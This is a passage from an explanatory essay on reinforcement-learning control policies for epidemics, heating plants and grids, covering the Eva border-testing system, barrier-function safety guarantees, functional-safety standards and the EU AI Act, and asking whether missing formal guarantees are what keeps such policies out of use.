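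The review found no methods that aim to limit the worst case rather than improve the average. Most of the models also treat people's compliance as fixed, although two let it vary with supplies of necessities or with how long restrictions have lasted. Bolshov and Chumachenko call for tests on future outbreaks before anyone relies on these policies.

A broader review by Liu and colleagues covers 19 papers, including work on vaccines, ventilators and testing. The only system it describes as deployed is Eva, which chose travellers to test at the Greek border. Liu and colleagues note that the studies use different diseases, measures and costs, so it is hard to tell which method works best.

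Comparisons with real governments are hard to interpret because nobody can rerun an epidemic to check whether people would have behaved as the model assumes. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) fits a model to intensive-care data from England and simulates 300 days under two controllers, a Q-learning policy and a rule that acts when the number of intensive-care patients crosses a threshold. In the simulations, both greatly reduced the load on intensive care compared with the government's actual strategy. The threshold rule's success also suggests that officials may be able to get some of the benefit from a policy they can read.

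### Why guarantees are harder here than in a plant

Small errors in an epidemic model can grow exponentially. Suppose a policy keeps the effective reproduction number at 0.9 in the model, but in reality the number is 1.1 because people have 22 percent more contacts than the model assumes. Starting from 1,000 infections, the tenth generation has

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 349 \quad\text{or}\quad 1{,}000 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 2{,}594$$

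new infections. The real number is about seven times the predicted one, and it is growing instead of shrinking. With the influenza parameters that Libin and colleagues use, ten generations take about four weeks. The toy hot-water tank is far more forgiving. If its heater were 20 percent weaker than the model assumes, it could still add 2.4 degrees per step, enough to make up for the largest draw of 2 degrees.

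A policy that reacts to new data would correct this error before ten generations had passed. If it tightens the measures after three generations, infections are less than twice the predicted number. But late data delay the correction. Researchers who worked on Eva found that published case counts most often lagged nine days behind the infection rate among travellers without symptoms. If infections double every five days, the true number is 3.5 times as high as the latest figures suggest.

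An authority cannot measure a pandemic's response repeatedly and recalibrate its model, as engineers can with a heating plant, because each pandemic happens once and differs from the last. Even if a policy had handled five independent pandemics without failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, by the same 95 percent bound that applies to days at a heating plant. Old records are a poor substitute because governments did not choose their measures at random, so off-policy evaluation has little evidence about the alternatives.

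The disease and the population also change while the policy is in use. A new variant can raise $R_0$ within weeks, and people may tire of restrictions or stay at home before anyone orders them to. When infections fall, it is hard to tell how much the policy contributed. Any proof would have to cover a range of such changes, and if the range is wide enough to be realistic, there might be no policy that is both safe and affordable.

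Training a school-closure policy on a real population is also mostly unacceptable, because exploration would include leaving schools open at the height of a deadly epidemic. These policies therefore have to be trained in simulators.

### Barrier functions for infection limits

Some researchers put the limit on infections directly into the controller with a barrier function. In the toy town, suppose the limit is 1,000 infections per generation, and no generation may use up more than a fifth of the remaining margin:

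$$I' \le I + 0.2\,(1{,}000 - I).$$

With $R_0 = 2.4$ and nearly everyone susceptible, this sets a minimum for the share of contacts that the measures must prevent.

| Current infections | Most allowed in the next generation | Contacts to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 280 | None |
| 200 | 360 | 25% |
| 500 | 600 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 58% |

The rule could also act as a shield around a learned policy, which would still choose which contacts to restrict.

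But the guarantee depends on the model's numbers. If $R_0$ is really 2.9, preventing 58 percent of contacts at the limit leads to about 1,200 infections in the next generation. If tests find only a quarter of infections, the town reaches the limit when the authority has counted just 250. The guarantee also requires strong enough measures. If people will accept only restrictions that prevent half of all contacts, the reproduction number starts at 1.2, and infections can keep growing until about a sixth of the town is immune. The shield may then have no action that keeps infections below the limit.

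*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, 2026) presents a controller for a modelled network of connected populations, each of which must keep its infections below a threshold despite errors in the disease parameters and measurements. The controller adds a safety margin to the ordinary barrier condition. One version uses a constant margin and lets infections come close to the threshold. The other varies the margin with the level of infection, because measurements are relatively noisier when there are few cases, and it applies stricter measures.

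The ordinary barrier condition was enough in simulations with low uncertainty, and the versions with margins provide formal guarantees when uncertainty is higher. The proof requires known limits on the errors, which may be unavailable early in an outbreak of a new disease. Delays need separate treatment, which is the subject of *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020).

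### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about one in six arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its choices for the following days.

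Eva treats the task as a multi-armed bandit, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each type of traveller, usually everyone from one country, corresponds to a machine, and each infected traveller found is a payout. Eva allocates most tests to the types with the highest estimated infection rates and reserves some for types with little test data, since an outbreak among untested travellers would go unnoticed.

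Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so raw percentages for small countries were unreliable. Eva therefore combines each country's results with the average for all types:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{w \cdot \text{average rate} + \text{positive tests}}{w + \text{tests}}.$$

The weight $w$ comes from the data. If it were 200, for example, a country with one positive result in 100 tests would get an estimate of 0.47 percent instead of 1 percent. With thousands of tests, the country's own results would mostly determine the estimate.

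Eva also had to avoid wasting tests while results were pending. An ordinary bandit algorithm would keep testing an uncertain type for up to two days, until the first results arrived. Eva reduces its uncertainty about a type as soon as it assigns a test, based on the expected result, and then moves on to other types.

The table shows how many asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found for each one that other methods would have found with the same number of tests.

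| Other method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| By cases per person in the country of origin | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| By deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| By share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The advantage shrank in October because fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them. Eva's designers estimated these ratios by reweighting Eva's records rather than running the methods side by side. Such estimates are more reliable for testing travellers than for a long sequence of closures, because each test is a separate decision and the weights do not multiply over time. The ratios measure how many infected travellers were found, not the effect on the epidemic inside Greece.

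Eva's design did not guarantee that it would find any particular share of infected travellers, but its mistakes could do only limited harm. A poor choice of whom to test wasted one test and led to a day or two of isolation, which Greece only recommended, according to *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*. An infected traveller whom Eva missed might well have got through under random testing too. Eva explored by testing some extra people, whereas a closure policy would have to explore by exposing people to infection or shutting their schools. The program could enforce the daily testing capacity at each border post exactly, because that limit applied directly to its actions.

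The designers did insist on one formal property. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues require that one additional positive test should never lower the estimate for any type of traveller. When they added a single positive case from one country to 67,154 records, a standard black-box method's estimates for individual countries changed by between −81 and +504 percent. The change made one country look much safer, although its rate had been high enough to prompt talks about travel restrictions. The researchers proved that their own method has the required property as the number of types grows without limit. The proof rules out a kind of behaviour that would have made officials lose trust in Eva, but it does not cover the epidemic.

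Officials also kept control of the decisions with larger consequences. Eva could recommend requiring a negative test before departure for travellers from a given country, a rule that cut non-essential travel from that country by about 39 percent. The government's COVID-19 task force and the prime minister's office made the final decision and applied the rule to ten countries that summer. The designers could in theory have calculated the best threshold for imposing it, but officials preferred not to commit to one so that they could consider other factors.

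## Is the missing guarantee really what prevents deployment?

Eva ran at the Greek border for almost three months without a guarantee about its effect on the epidemic, but no learned closure policy has been used outside simulation. The missing guarantee could explain this difference, because a closure policy's mistakes would do much more harm than Eva's. But closure policies also lack reliable inputs, an agreed objective and a way to test them in the real world, and any one of these could have kept them out of use.

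### The case for the claim

Verification researchers claim most firmly that missing guarantees prevent deployment. Marzari and colleagues call them a major barrier but cite no study of operators or abandoned projects to support this. Delgrange calls the ability to guarantee correctness elusive, yet opens the same paper by listing energy management and epidemic mitigation among the real-world tasks that reinforcement learning has mastered. Such remarks explain why the research matters to the people doing it, but they are weak evidence of why a plant manager turned a project down.

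Actual deployments provide better evidence. In three of them, the lack of a guarantee made the project smaller or slower but did not stop it. Engineers at the ETA Research Factory restricted their policy to a few coarse settings, Google kept its program within a narrow operating range, and a Chinese data centre at first handed over control of only 4 of its 11 cooling units.

Any projects that the missing guarantee did stop would be hard to find, because an idea that an operator rejects at the first meeting rarely leads to a publication. The systems in use are therefore a biased sample. It is also hard to observe what operators would do with a guarantee, because hardly anyone can offer one. Of the verification tools that Marzari and colleagues compare, only three can check more than one decision at a time.

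### What functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning control systems. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that work continuously, the table gives each level's failure-rate limit, the failure-free running time needed to demonstrate it at 95 percent confidence, and the 2010 edition's advice on formally proving software.

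| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free time needed | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years | Highly recommended |

The standard applies the numerical limits mainly to hardware, which fails at random, so developers do not test software for 340 years. For software, it lists methods of design, review and testing that become stricter with each level. A developer can leave out a highly recommended method but has to justify the omission, so even at SIL 4 a formal proof is not strictly compulsory.

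A neural network fits this scheme badly because reviewers expect to trace each part of a program back to a written requirement, and individual weights don't correspond to requirements. The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This is a real barrier for a policy that is itself the safety function.

Most designs avoid this problem by keeping the policy out of the safety function. *Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, includes designs in which conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI system controls. For example, an independent limiter can shut off a boiler's burner when the water gets too hot, whatever the policy does.

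The policy's behaviour still matters because it affects how often the limiter is needed. Suppose the limiter fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If ordinary control triggers it once in ten years, the boiler overheats about once in 10,000 years, but with a policy that triggers it every month, this rises to about once in 83 years. IEC 61508 also uses a different measure for a safety function, dangerous failures per hour, if it is needed more than once a year. An engineer therefore needs evidence of how often the policy triggers the limiter, which is practical to get by testing. Three years of testing without triggering the limiter would support, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of at most once a year.

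### Energy supply under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. They therefore cannot directly explain why so few learned policies have been used outside simulation so far, although some companies may already be planning for them.

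According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in use before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a heating policy that needs regular retraining, it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change.

The amendment also redefined "safety component". Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for optimisation unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old definition risked applying the high-risk label more widely than the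 risks justified.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendment, set a narrower test. To count as a safety component, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical, so the same controller could be high-risk in one town's heating network but not in another's. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. By 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted a final version.

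The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, along with detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. Its examples of uses that are not high-risk include forecasting electricity demand and forecasting grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although, according to the page, a malfunction in the imbalance forecasting could affect the grid's stability.

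None of the energy examples is a learned policy that runs a plant, so the classification of such a policy has to be inferred. A cost-saving policy in a factory would probably fall outside the rules, because its purpose is optimisation and the factory does not supply heat to the public. A policy that runs a city's district heating in winter is harder to classify, since a long failure could endanger residents, but a reliable backup might prevent that harm. A policy that switches power lines to relieve overloads would probably be high-risk if a designated grid operator used it. The Commission makes a similar distinction for road traffic, classifying software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but not software that only analyses traffic flow.

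### Evidence, oversight and robustness

High-risk status does not require formal proof. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights organisation, lists record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness among the main requirements. The provider must also have a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before the AI system goes into use. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body.

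The wording of the Act suits statistical evidence better than proof. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance by the provider. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system, and Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. A proof could form part of the technical documentation, but a provider could also comply with tests, monitoring and a fallback controller. The fallback controller may meet the robustness requirement or keep the system out of the high-risk category.

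### Public-health tools

The Act's high-risk list mostly omits the policies with the largest consequences in an epidemic. It has no entry for software that recommends closing schools or restricting travel for a whole population. The nearest entries concern decisions about individuals. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and health services, dispatch ambulances or prioritize emergency patients. The entry on emergency services excludes software for general disaster forecasting.

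A tool that ranks individual patients for scarce treatment could therefore be high-risk, while one that divides vaccines among regions probably would not be. A successor to Eva, the one learned epidemic policy with a record of real use, might well be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess the health risk posed by people entering a member state. The Act may well leave out closure policies, even though their mistakes could do far more damage. If closure policies remain unused in Europe, the list is unlikely to be the reason.

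### What conventional control and human judgement can prove

The first argument against the claim concerns the alternatives to a learned policy. Lademann and colleagues describe the usual industrial controller as a combination of two-threshold on-off rules with PID controllers, which correct a measured error according to its size, duration and rate of change. In the toy tank, a rule that switches the heater on below 60 °C and off above 70 °C keeps the temperature between 58 and 73 °C forever once it is in that range. The proof takes a few lines, but like the proof for the neural network, it assumes that the draw never exceeds 2 degrees per step.

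Engineers rarely extend such proofs to a whole plant, where dozens of control loops interact. Trane's conventional controller did not always keep measurements within their limits either, and no algorithm can determine, for every linear system under model predictive control, whether it is globally asymptotically stable. Human decisions have even less formal support. Grid operators choose switching actions largely from experience, and the governments that closed schools in 2020 had no proof and, in most cases, no precise specification to prove.

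This comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods. Conventional controllers have long records, and engineers can usually explain their failures. If 1,000 similar buildings have used the same rules for ten years without a serious failure, the 3/$n$ rule puts the failure rate at no more than about one in 3,300 building-years. A new policy has no record, and each retraining may invalidate part of the record it builds up. The Go programs also showed that a learned policy can have a systematic fault despite excellent average results. Operators therefore have good reason to demand more evidence for a learned policy, which could be a proof or a long record of operation with a reliable fallback.

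### Costs, data and small savings

Lademann and colleagues group the difficulties of deployment into seven categories, which include the system's state and the controller's explainability but not a missing formal proof. Building and validating a detailed simulator takes substantial effort, and manufacturers often do not disclose how their equipment's local controls work. Even in the research factory, which has far more sensors than an ordinary plant, the sensors cannot accurately determine how much heat is in the storage tanks. Forecasts of heat demand depend on production and may not exist. Retraining after a change to the plant generally also requires a new search for good training settings.

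The savings must cover the cost of all this. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, 35 hours of work would use up the roughly $3,500 a year that the policy saved in the longest comparison at the Chinese data centre. At the ETA Research Factory, the saving disappeared when the policy moved from the simulator to the plant. A proof would not have created a saving at either site, and preparing one would have added to the cost. Larger sites can spread that cost over more equipment, which may be one reason most of the successful examples are data centres and large commercial buildings.

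Liability is another obstacle. If a policy lets a production process get too cold and spoils a batch, the plant's owner, the policy's supplier and the company that installed the sensors may all blame one another. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product, but it does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the parties will often have to settle such disputes through their contracts. Nobody appears to have counted the projects that this uncertainty has stopped. A guarantee with explicit assumptions could help. If the supplier has proved the policy safe for draws of up to 2 degrees and the factory draws 4, it is much clearer who has to pay.

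### Use without proof

The cooling controllers and Eva ran without proofs of their most important outcomes. In cooling, local controls could override the policy, and at the Greek border each mistake did limited harm. Power-grid switching and epidemic closures lack comparable protection, and policies for them have stayed in simulation. This pattern fits the view that operators need a limit on harm but not necessarily a proof about the policy. It also has other explanations. Google, for example, had its own data, engineers and buildings, so it avoided many of the problems an outside supplier would face.

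Language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as writing code, are a much larger example of systems used without formal guarantees. Delgrange notes that reinforcement learning has become central to the later stages of training these models, and thinks they lack the formal basis needed for long-term reliability. Companies still use them widely in 2026, relying on tests, monitoring and, in some cases, written safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

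The use of these agents shows that a missing guarantee need not prevent adoption when the benefits are large, but it does not show that the risks are small. Programmers can also often review an agent's code and undo a mistake before it does harm, which is not possible with a power cut or an infection.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views predict different behaviour in several situations.

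| Observation | If the missing guarantee is the main barrier | If cost and weak gains are the main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants install a certified fallback, with no change in savings | Adoption rises | Adoption hardly changes |
| Energy prices double | Adoption hardly changes | Adoption rises |
| Suppliers offer a proved policy with slightly lower savings | Operators choose it | Operators choose the unproved one, or neither |
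| Researchers examine abandoned projects | Most failed at safety approval | Most failed earlier, over data, integration or payback time |

If a certified fallback raised adoption, that would show that operators wanted protection from the policy's mistakes, but not necessarily a proof about the policy itself. The third comparison would test more directly whether they wanted such a proof. The study would also have to be large. If 5 percent of ordinary heating networks adopted learned control and 10 percent of those with a certified fallback did, researchers would need about 430 networks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

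The AI Act may provide a natural experiment after December 2027. If the final guidelines keep the rule about designated organisations, similar heating networks will face different duties for the same safety-related controller. A drop in adoption among designated networks would suggest that the burden of evidence matters. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that operators need not tell their suppliers whether they have been designated, so researchers may struggle to sort networks into the right groups. Designated networks are also likely to be larger, and size affects both the possible savings and the harm a failure could do.
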